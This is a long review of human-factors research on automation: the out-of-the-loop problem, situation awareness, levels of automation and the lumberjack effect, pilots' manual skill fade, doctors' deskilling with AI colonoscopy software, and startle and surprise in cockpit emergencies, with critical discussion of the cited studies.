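The displays may also give operators little to learn from. An automatic controller that corrects for a fault keeps the readings near normal until the fault is too large to correct. Bainbridge called this camouflage. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, which kept the pilot from seeing what was happening to the aircraft. Once the autopilot was no longer compensating, the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered control.

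When automation fails, people who had not been controlling the system themselves can perform worse than people who had. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It can have several causes, including inattention and lost skill. The experiments below are meant to isolate the effect of not knowing what the system is currently doing.

### Measuring what an operator knows

Psychologists use the term situation awareness for knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. For example, an operator perceives that a tank is a third full, comprehends that this is too little for the next stage of the process, and projects that the pump will run dry in ten minutes.

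Endsley also devised a way to measure situation awareness. The researcher freezes a simulation at random moments, asks the operator questions at all three levels, and compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation. This captures what operators know at that moment, before they can work out the answer with hindsight. However, it relies on memory, whereas an operator in a real control room can look at the dial again.

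In an experiment that Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995, participants chose routes for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. The experiment compared five levels of control, ranging from people deciding alone to the program deciding and acting without them. In between, the program recommended a choice, acted if the person agreed, or acted unless the person objected. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

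People who had left more of the decisions to the program were less aware of the situation and took longer to decide after it failed. They could report the basic facts roughly as well as people who had decided for themselves, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the journey.

Endsley and Kiris considered three explanations for the loss of awareness: lapses of attention, poorer feedback from the system, and a shift from active to passive processing of information. In passive processing, a person follows what another controller does and agrees or disagrees, without planning or choosing anything. The participants had evidently been looking at the information, so Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause.

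Their conclusion fits the results, but they reached it largely by elimination. They varied who made the decision and could only infer how people had been thinking. Handing decisions to a program also deprives people of practice at making them, which could slow them down afterwards even if their awareness were perfect. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to find people who recovered badly despite staying mentally active, or despite understanding the system well, and Endsley's next experiment found both.

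### Ten ways to divide a task

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had thirty students play a simple game. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Players earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for those that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy.

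Endsley and Kaber split the task into monitoring the screen, proposing options, choosing one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation by who did what. The person monitored alone at level 1, the computer monitored alone at level 10, and the two shared the monitoring at the levels between.

| Level | Proposes options | Chooses | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | person | person | person |
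| 2. Action support | person | person | both |
| 3. Batch processing | person | person | computer |
| 4. Shared control | both | person | both |
| 5. Decision support | both | person | computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | both | both | computer |
| 7. Rigid system | computer | person | computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | both | computer | computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | computer | computer | computer |
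| 10. Full automation | computer | computer | computer |

Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random, and the student had to control everything by hand for a minute. In the other two, the game froze three times for questions about awareness.

While the automation worked, people gained most from having the computer carry out their choices, but this arrangement hurt them when the automation failed. The article Kaber and Endsley published two years earlier describes the recoveries in more detail. People took the longest to regain control after batch processing and automated decision making, and they then dealt with the fewest boxes. At both of these levels of automation, boxes went into a queue for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought players had concentrated on what would come next and so overlooked what was happening at the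 time, including the failure.

The results for awareness were quite different. Only comprehension varied with the level of automation, and it was better at the levels where the computer did some or all of the choosing (6, 8, 9 and 10) than at any other level, including manual control. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to people having more time to take in the screen when they had fewer jobs.

These results fit poorly with the idea that passive processing causes the out-of-the-loop problem. In batch processing, people devised every strategy and made every choice themselves, yet they were among the slowest to recover. In automated decision making, people had comparatively good awareness of the game but still recovered poorly. The people who recovered poorly had all stopped carrying out the actions themselves.

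However, the experiment was small, with thirty people playing two failure trials each, an average of six trials for each level of automation. Part of the delay may also have been the time people took to notice the failure, which is a separate problem from not knowing the state of the game. Endsley points to two later studies in which people with better awareness did take over faster after a problem with the automation, so awareness and takeover speed are probably related in some tasks.

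### The lumberjack effect

If automation improves ordinary work but weakens the response to failure, designers face a trade-off. Christopher Wickens, the psychologist whose tracking experiments compared controllers with watchers, later called it the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) defines it in terms of the degree of automation (DOA). A machine has a higher degree of automation if it takes on later stages of a task or does more of the work within a stage. In a hospital, for example, a machine might draw attention to a patient's abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and give the drug through an automatic pump.

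Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues had tested the idea in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original reports gave the size of the effects, so they worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, with ties where the results did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Ignoring ties, it is

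τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It runs from 1, when the rankings match perfectly, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. The averages for higher degrees of automation were:

- **routine performance:** 0.51, from 16 experiments
- **manual performance after the automation broke down:** −0.34, from nine
- **situation awareness:** −0.29, from 11
- **workload as people rated it:** −0.24, from 12

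All four are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence on failure is much weaker than the evidence on routine work. Five of the nine experiments found that people did worse by hand after more automation. For awareness, five of 11 found a loss, four found no difference and two found a gain. The average only just reached statistical significance. Tau also doesn't measure the size of a loss, so a condition that made people half a second slower could produce the same value as one that made them crash.

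The trade-off was steepest in six experiments that compared a system that analysed information with a more automated one that chose an action. The average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues linked this to the generation effect, the finding that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. Operators keep working out the state of the system when they have to choose each action, but not when the automation chooses for them.

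The figure of −0.90 should be read with caution because, judging from the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same laboratory in Berlin.

### Help with a failing life-support system

One of the two is *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). It suits this question because an alarm announced every fault, so participants only had to find out what was wrong and deal with it.

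The 56 participants, all engineering students, looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When an alarm came on, they had to identify which of nine malfunctions had occurred and order the right repair. The repair took a minute, during which they had to control the affected part by hand. They also had two smaller side tasks. One group had an aid that diagnosed the fault, a second had one that also recommended what to do, and a third had one that also carried out the recommended steps once they approved. A fourth group had no aid. After a day of training, everyone worked through five 40-minute blocks, with the aids available only in the middle three.

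People who had an aid diagnosed nearly all the faults correctly, compared with 91 percent in the group without one. Those whose aid also carried out the repair took about 21 seconds to order it, compared with 28 seconds for people with the other two aids.

In the last block, people worked without the aids. All the groups diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster, probably because of practice. But they differed in how long the oxygen level stayed outside its limits during a fault. People whose aid had diagnosed or recommended were much better at controlling it than in the first block, while those whose aid had done everything were slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues called this evidence weak, and the difference emerged when they combined the diagnosis and recommendation groups.

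Manzey and colleagues detected harm only when the aid carried out the actions, not when it just chose them. This is closer to what Endsley and Kaber found with their coloured boxes than to the pooled analysis, which suggests that harm begins a step earlier. The people who did worse could still diagnose the faults, so lack of practice at controlling the oxygen explains their trouble at least as well as a poor understanding of what the system was doing.

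The experiment is a mild test of a sudden handover because participants had used their aids for only two hours and took over after a short break, with no fault already under way. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) offers some indirect support for keeping people involved in the final action. Pilots reacted faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified targets but they released the weapons themselves than when the computer did everything. However, these reactions were measured while the automation was working, and recovering after it fails is a different task.

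### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues also included one fault that the aids diagnosed wrongly. They had warned participants that the aids were not perfect, and the displays contained everything needed to find the mistake. Even so, 18 of the 42 people with aids accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly. The share who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three aids.

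Seven of these 18 people had skipped some of the checks, but the other 11 had called up every reading they needed. People who found the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had in earlier blocks, apparently because something looked wrong, while those who missed it moved on at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suggested that some had looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in.

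This resembles the result of the route-planning experiment, in which people knew the facts but not what they meant. It also suggests that operators can lack a correct picture of the system even just after looking at the right displays. In that case the aid had given them a wrong picture, and checking it did not help unless they thought about what they saw.

Pilots can make the same mistake. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 simulator study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also told them what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something did not fit. Their performance fell further when the faulty aid also recommended an action.

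Greater automation does not always make people less careful. In a 2002 experiment with an earlier version of the life-support task, Lorenz and colleagues found that people recovered better from a breakdown if they had used an aid that acted unless they vetoed it. These people had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. They also had a fixed period in which to object, and this difference in time pressure makes the comparison hard to interpret. Still, the result suggests that what people do while the machine is working may matter more than how automated it is.

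### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of the experiments in the pooled analysis used students who had learned a task a few hours or days before. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that these results would carry over to professionals who had run a plant for years. Their paper *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports results from licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews used a computerised procedure to test the plant's pressure relief system, carrying out the steps by hand or with one of three degrees of automation.

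During each test a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation had better situation awareness, although the lumberjack effect predicts that they would know less about the plant and handle the fault worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect of automation on how well crews handled the fault, and they did not find the expected fall in workload. They concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

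Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the model. The valve failed, but the computerised procedure kept working. A tool that helps crews through a fault might well improve their response, but the model concerns what happens when the tool itself stops or gives wrong advice. With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. Jamieson and Skraaning also had not measured routine performance, which is half of the trade-off.

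The most serious objection is about awareness, because the gain in awareness was the main finding against the model. Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators how important various plant readings were at that point. As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, an operator can know that the state of a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The measure may partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave this result little weight.

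Endsley agrees with most of these criticisms, but she thinks the stuck valve was a fair test because many real failures of automation are of that kind. It hardly matters to operators whether engineers would assign the fault to the plant or to the automation, because either way they have been following along while a machine did the work and now have to understand a problem. She does object that the valve stuck open in all four scenarios. After the first, the crews were probably expecting it.

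The experiment therefore does not show that professionals are immune, but there is little direct evidence that they suffer the same losses as students. Only three of the 18 pooled experiments used experts. In one, from 2005, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave 20 experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the aid when it worked. When it was unreliable, they did somewhat worse than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

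Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts go back further than this experiment. In a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they listed seven control-room studies run between 1997 and 2004, mostly in the simulator of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Replying to another researcher, they said that realistic simulator work had led them to doubt the predictive value of level-of-automation models. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues also found good results for heavy automation in a complex control task. Workload fell as automation increased, even when operations were disrupted, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. However, a disruption that the automation can help with is easier on the operator than a breakdown of the automation itself.

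Endsley replies that a few experiments in which operators kept track of the system do not refute the lumberjack effect, because the claim is that automation makes losing track more likely. Endsley adds that accident reports contain many cases of experienced crews losing track. The point about probability is fair, but the accident reports lack a comparison group, as Perrow complained.

She also offers an explanation for why awareness improved in some experiments. Automation frees attention, which people can use to watch the system if they have nothing else to do. Once they have other tasks, their attention goes elsewhere and the benefit disappears. Neither the nuclear crews nor the students playing with coloured boxes had a competing task. But participants in the route-planning experiment also had only one task, and their awareness fell. The pooled analysis found no sign that the number of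 tasks made a difference, although it included too few experiments to rule one out.

The way laboratories produce failures may contribute to the problem. The psychologist Shayne Loft has said that in such research, including his own, participants usually encounter a fixed number of failures at random, so they can learn how often the automation fails but not under what conditions. In aviation and defence, he saw people who had learned to predict when they would need to step in. An operator who expects trouble can start working out what the system is doing before the alarm sounds, as the plant operators did when they came in half an hour early.

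## Losing the skill to act

An operator can notice and understand a failure but still handle it badly from lack of practice. This loss of ability through disuse, called skill fade, develops over months or years, whereas an operator can lose track of what a process is doing within a single shift. Perrow put loss of skill first on his list of monitoring's effects on people, but Bainbridge explained how it would cause trouble at the controls.

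### How an unpractised operator makes things worse

Bainbridge began with studies of process operators moving a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators needed few actions to bring the output quickly and smoothly to the new level, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. She wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly gain (how large a correction to make) and timing (when to make it). An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore handle the plant like a beginner.

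A simple calculation shows what happens when an operator misjudges the gain. Suppose a reading is off target, and each correction moves it by k times the right amount:

new error = (1 − k) × old error

If the operator's correction is the right size, one is enough. If it is 1.5 times the size needed, the reading ends up half as far off on the other side, and the operator has to correct it again. If each correction is more than twice the size needed, every swing is larger than the last. Bad timing can also cause overcorrection, because an operator who sees no change after a few seconds may make a second correction before the first has taken effect.

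Practised operators know in advance what an action will do, but unpractised ones have to wait and see. Bainbridge thought this would be especially confusing after a failure. A strange reading might mean that the plant is faulty, or only that the operator has overcorrected. Undoing overcorrections also adds work when the plant is likely to need unusual actions anyway.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, describes a landing at Nottingham East Midlands Airport. The pilots of an Airbus A321 had chosen to fly the approach by hand in fairly good weather. They forgot to set the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, for an approach, so it did not prompt them to descend and they ended up slightly too high. They switched it off and continued on the basic instruments. They had enough distance left to correct the error,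 but the aircraft oscillated around the approach path and lost too much speed. It landed heavily with its nose high and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and called the pilot's inadequate manual flying a significant factor. This finding does not show whether the pilot had once flown better by hand.

### Hands, procedures and diagnosis

The different abilities used in flying may fade at different rates. In 1971 Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months, and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

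Airline pilots do not stop flying, so they might keep more of these abilities. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) note in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that many airlines let pilots switch off the automation for practice, and that all pilots are supposed to monitor it when it is on. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each spent about five hours in a full flight simulator at a NASA research centre. The copilot, who was working with the experimenters, carried out routine requests but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

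To test hand-flying skills, the pilots followed a programmed route with full automation, by hand with the flight director, and by hand with only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised the last of these. Even so, the pilots mostly flew well. On the way in to the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10 percent of cases in both kinds of manual flying, compared with 2 percent with full automation, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble in the busy climb after abandoning a landing, when they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two manual conditions.

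Navigation went much worse. The pilots had to find their way with radio beacons and a paper chart, without the flight computer that normally tracks the route. All had trained thoroughly with beacons, but none still practised with them. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But four never set the final course printed on the chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three went below the minimum altitude. Some read out an altitude from the chart but did not descend to it. Only one completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Casner and colleagues thought that the pilots had failed to keep checking where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

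To test diagnosis, they introduced three instrument faults and disabled the warnings that would have announced them. The numbers are out of 16 pilots.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
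| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, but many did not follow it up. All five pilots who failed to check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. In the airspeed test, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half of them got between four and 13 warnings before they resolved the problem. Pilots who said their airline's training sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar faults.

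These results fit the older finding that people retain manual skills better than cognitive ones. However, Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they could not measure a decline in skill. Some of the errors may reflect only how hard the tasks were.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The more often pilots' minds wandered, the more navigation errors they made (a correlation of 0.56) and the more stall warnings they got in the airspeed test (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the automation does, and lose them if they let their thoughts drift. But daydreaming in the simulator may itself cause mistakes, even in pilots who have lost no skill.

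### Recent practice and long experience

Ebbatson's thesis gives a finer measure of hand skill. He tested 66 pilots in a full Boeing 737-300 simulator straight after their regular licence check, though his main analyses cover about 50. They had between 500 and 17,900 hours of commercial experience. Each flew level, approached the runway and climbed away again in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. An examiner rated the handling of 78 percent of them as good and the other 22 percent as tolerable but notably weaker, although none had failed the licence check.

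Ebbatson also recorded how accurately the pilots flew and how much they moved the controls, separating slow movements from fast ones. On the approach, pilots with better marks generally moved the wheel and column less. Bainbridge's account predicts this, since someone who judges a correction well has less to undo.

The number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the previous month predicted some of these measures, even after Ebbatson allowed for total flying hours, which predicted none of them. Pilots with more recent practice held their speed more steadily on the approach (a correlation of −0.44 between practice and variation in speed) and made fewer control movements of several kinds. Years spent in less automated aircraft were related to how pilots moved the controls in the other parts of the flight, but not to how accurately they flew.

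We should not rely too heavily on the individual correlations. Ebbatson compared practice with dozens of measures, so some probably reached significance by chance. Judging by his published probabilities, he also used a more lenient test for recent practice than for long-term experience, although the link with speed would have passed the stricter test. Pilots can also choose when to switch off the autopilot, and those who fly well may do so more often. Ebbatson acknowledged that pilots' attitudes may influence how much they practise, since some were wary of straying outside the limits if they flew by hand.

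Long-haul pilots make fewer approaches and landings than short-haul pilots, whatever their total hours. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann found that long-haul pilots also followed the approach path less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy much better than total experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) also found that practice and training affected how well 57 Airbus pilots flew a 45-minute approach and landing on basic instruments.

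Casner found that pilots who practised flew no better by hand, which seems to contradict this. But very few of them practised without the flight director, and Casner counted only large errors, such as a deviation of more than 300 feet, whereas Ebbatson could detect a slightly unsteady speed. Without practice, pilots probably fly less precisely by hand within weeks or months, but most still stay within safe limits on an ordinary flight.

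### Doctors with an AI assistant

The best-known recent evidence on skill fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still steers the camera, searches the bowel and decides what to remove. Because the software only assists these doctors, their results are indirect evidence about operators who monitor a machine that does the whole job.

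In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4 percent of the 648 after it. After the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31 percent lower following the introduction.

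The study was observational, and other things changed besides the software. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of the relevant procedures in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The doctors were busier, and the patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture. The largest falls came at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, where some decline was likely even without AI. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

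The detection rate with AI is also hard to interpret. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before they had it. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, with the software only partly making up for the decline, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate with and without AI.

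Even if the fall was real, skill fade may not have caused it. The doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and they still did almost half of these procedures without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the software was off. That could happen within days and might reverse as quickly.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors had shifted their effort from spotting polyps to other parts of the examination. They did not think this harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the software fails. But the Polish study did not measure doctors' attention to those other parts, so it cannot show that they gained anything in exchange. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that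 the field now needed rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

Two other studies found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3 percent of procedures before they had AI, 26.7 percent while they used it, and 27.2 percent after it was taken away, with no significant change.

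Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the Polish effect might be temporary, appearing while doctors switch between working with and without AI and disappearing once the software is gone. In a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues installed AI in half of a hospital's examination rooms, so doctors there also worked both ways. Detection without AI did not decline over three years, which makes Pedersen's explanation less likely, although ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss. The software did not help experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may instead have kept their skill because they never relied much on it.

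### The operators who come next

Bainbridge worried that later operators would never learn the skills that earlier ones could lose through lack of practice. The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand, and she wrote that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. She thought people learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing what happens, and that classroom teaching without practice would mean little to them and soon be forgotten.

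This is a reason to be less confident that hand skills will last. Casner's pilots had all practised flying on basic instruments during their early training, and Casner and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold if future training gave it less weight. Operators who never learn these skills well will not have them to fall back on. Later operators might also be worse at noticing trouble if experience of control makes people better at monitoring, as it did in Kessel and Wickens's study.

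So far, age is not a reliable guide to how much experience operators have without automation. Ebbatson found senior pilots who had spent nearly their whole careers in highly automated aircraft, and younger ones who had started in older aircraft at small airlines or freight carriers. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial come closer to the people Bainbridge had in mind. They found more polyps with AI, and after losing it they did about as well as before. But each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, and three did 25 or fewer in the final phase. None of these studies followed people who had worked with automation from their first day.

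### How much skill fade can explain

Skill fade from months of disuse cannot be the main cause of poor takeovers in the laboratory experiments on cursor tracking and life support, which ended within days.

By contrast, the examiner told Ebbatson's pilots beforehand that they would have one engine and no automation, and let them get the feel of the aircraft before the exercise started. Although nothing took them by surprise, some still flew noticeably worse than others, and recent practice partly predicted which ones. Lack of practice and a sudden handover can evidently each make operators do badly without the other.

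To compare the two effects, researchers would need experienced operators who had practised recently and others who had not. Half of each group would take over after monitoring for a long time, and half would already be in control when the equipment failed. If practice mattered mostly for those who had been monitoring, the two problems would be making each other worse. The studies of pilots described here varied practice or automation, but none combined them in this way.

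How much lost skill explains probably depends on the failure. It explains little about the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, whose officers were still plotting positions by hand. It may better explain how pilots responded to false airspeed readings in Casner's simulator. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, and 15 identified the problem, but most did not add thrust at the first stall warning.

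## The first minutes after control returns

Casner's pilots showed that people can notice a failure, understand it and know how to fly, yet still do badly in the first minutes. Their disorientation can mean that they flinch, feel baffled, search for an explanation, fixate on a few readings, hold back or do the wrong thing.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex in which a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, such as a pistol shot, makes people blink, tense the face and neck, and stop what they are doing. The first measurable responses come 10 to 20 milliseconds after the stimulus, according to Landman's 2019 Delft doctoral thesis, *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*. The reflex is soon over, but the stress that follows lasts longer if the person decides the threat is real. In early laboratory work, Richard Thackray found that a startling stimulus disrupted pilots' tracking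 for at least 30 seconds.

Surprise is the mismatch between events and what a person expected. It develops more slowly than startle, and its length depends on how long the person takes to explain what happened. A pilot can be surprised without being startled, as when an autopilot quietly does something odd. Lightning in a thunderstorm can startle a pilot who expected it. Pilots mention surprise much more often than startle, with 902 cases compared with 134 in US incident reports from 1994 to 2013, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*.

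A takeover request can itself startle the operator. Landman describes a 2016 simulator study in which pilots broke off the same landing twice, once in quiet conditions and once with an unexpected fire alarm and the sound of an explosion. The noise did not require any change of plan, but a third of the pilots started the manoeuvre late. An alarm loud enough that nobody can miss it may therefore slightly delay the response.

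### Replacing a wrong explanation

In 2017, Landman and four colleagues published a model of startle and surprise, which the thesis reprints. The model starts with an ordinary loop in which a person perceives something, interprets it, acts, and perceives the result. The person's current explanation of the situation, called a frame, guides each step. For example, a pilot who believes the aircraft is in a gentle left turn knows which instruments to check and what they should show.

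A reading that conflicts clearly enough with the frame surprises the pilot. The pilot can then dismiss the reading as a mistake, add detail to the frame, or replace the frame. Landman and colleagues call this last option reframing. People tend to put off reframing because it takes effort. They may also replace one wrong explanation with another, particularly one they have just used.

Landman and colleagues give the example of a Boeing 737 approaching Brisbane at night in 2013. The aircraft began to climb because someone had accidentally selected the wrong autopilot mode. The crew quickly noticed and disconnected the autopilot. Later the aircraft started to bank left, because the rudder was slightly off centre and the autopilot was no longer correcting for it. The crew blamed the autopilot again and took 80 seconds to realise that it was off.

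Stress makes reframing harder. It reduces working memory and the ability to switch between tasks, both of which people need to compare explanations. It also draws their attention away from their goals and towards whatever seems most threatening. Pilots may then react to readings one at a time, without seeing how they are related. Failing to make sense of the readings is also stressful, which can narrow their attention further.

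The model organises earlier findings but does not quantify any of its links, so it is easy to fit to an accident afterwards. Landman did test some of its predictions in two experiments, one in a simulator and one in a real aircraft. Non-pilots were misled about which way the aircraft was banked and then had to level the wings. The false expectation led some of them to misread the artificial horizon and roll the wrong way. They did this too quickly for stress to explain it, so a wrong frame can apparently cause a wrong action even in someone who is calm.

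Perrow's argument depends on a different claim, that people find it harder to make sense of a surprise after a long period of automated flight. Landman and colleagues make this claim in passing, citing a theory that people have less attention available when they have had too little to do. None of the experiments in the thesis compared pilots who had been watching an autopilot with pilots who had been flying by hand.

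### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, measured how surprise affects pilots' performance of a task they have just practised. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot's first job is to lower the nose. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, learned a standard recovery and practised it in a moving simulator. They then met the same stall twice, once expecting it and once by surprise, and half of them had the surprise first.

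In one run, the pilots knew that a stall would come as they passed a landmark. In the other, they believed they had moved on to a part of the session about illusions of movement. Just before the landmark, the experimenter asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale beside the throttle, and a sudden tailwind caused the stall while they were looking down. The numbers are out of 20 pilots.

| Step in the recovery | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
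|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Lowered the nose before anything else | 16 | 6 |
| Lowered it enough, without pulling up too soon | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

Pilots took 2.0 seconds on average to respond to the expected stall and 4.1 seconds to the unexpected one. No pilot followed more of the procedure when surprised, and 14 of the 20 followed less of it. All of them recovered safely, and the surprise increased their average height loss by less than 200 feet.

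The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 for the unexpected stall and 1.4 for the expected one. They also reported more startle in the unexpected stall, but their anxiety did not differ significantly and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both runs. This suggests that surprise can interfere with a procedure without unusual stress. But part of the delay must have come from the pilots looking away from the instruments, and Landman and colleagues caution against reading too much into the times. Distraction is a less convincing explanation for why pilots did the steps in the wrong order.

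The pilots appear to have been flying by hand before both stalls. If so, surprise can disrupt people who are already in control, even without passive monitoring. Monitoring could still add to the disruption, because a pilot who has watched an autopilot work perfectly for years probably expects more firmly that it will keep working.

A later experiment, reported in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), found more of an effect from startle. In it, 26 professional pilots flew eight short flights in a simulated twin-propeller aircraft. Six of the flights included an event such as an engine failure, a lightning strike, or a load of cargo sliding towards the tail. Around the time of each event, the pilots heard a series of spoken numbers and had to click once for odd and twice for even. Slow answers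 were a sign that the pilots had little attention to spare.

Each extra point on a five-point startle scale was associated with a 49-millisecond delay. Surprise was not significantly associated with speed after Chen and colleagues adjusted for startle and for differences between events and pilots. The events themselves mattered more. Even after the same adjustments, pilots responded about a quarter of a second more slowly during the engine failure than during a normal take-off. They recovered quickly from the lightning, which was the most startling event but required no action. When they had to fight the controls, they stayed slow for all 28 seconds measured.

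These results do not contradict the stall experiment, because clicking in response to numbers does not require a person to explain anything. Chen and colleagues suggested that their events may have been too simple to need much reframing. But not every slow response should be treated as a sign of confusion, since simply dealing with a failure takes up attention.

### How people decide in an emergency

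Perrow described much the same behaviour in 1982 but didn't treat it as a breakdown. He contrasted two views of how people make decisions. In the engineers' view, which he admitted exaggerating, a person diagnoses the problem, lists the possible actions, compares them and picks the best. In the view he took from social science, people search in familiar places and take the first option that seems acceptable. If it doesn't work, they usually change their diagnosis instead of trying the next option on a list.

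Emergencies make this habit stronger. Perrow wrote that operators, and experts too, then attend to a few variables that may not be the right ones. They search and experiment little, and heavily discount information that conflicts with their first explanation. He thought that they are usually right, and that newspapers report the times when they are wrong. Habitual decisions are quick and take little effort, and someone who stopped to examine every possibility might run out of time.

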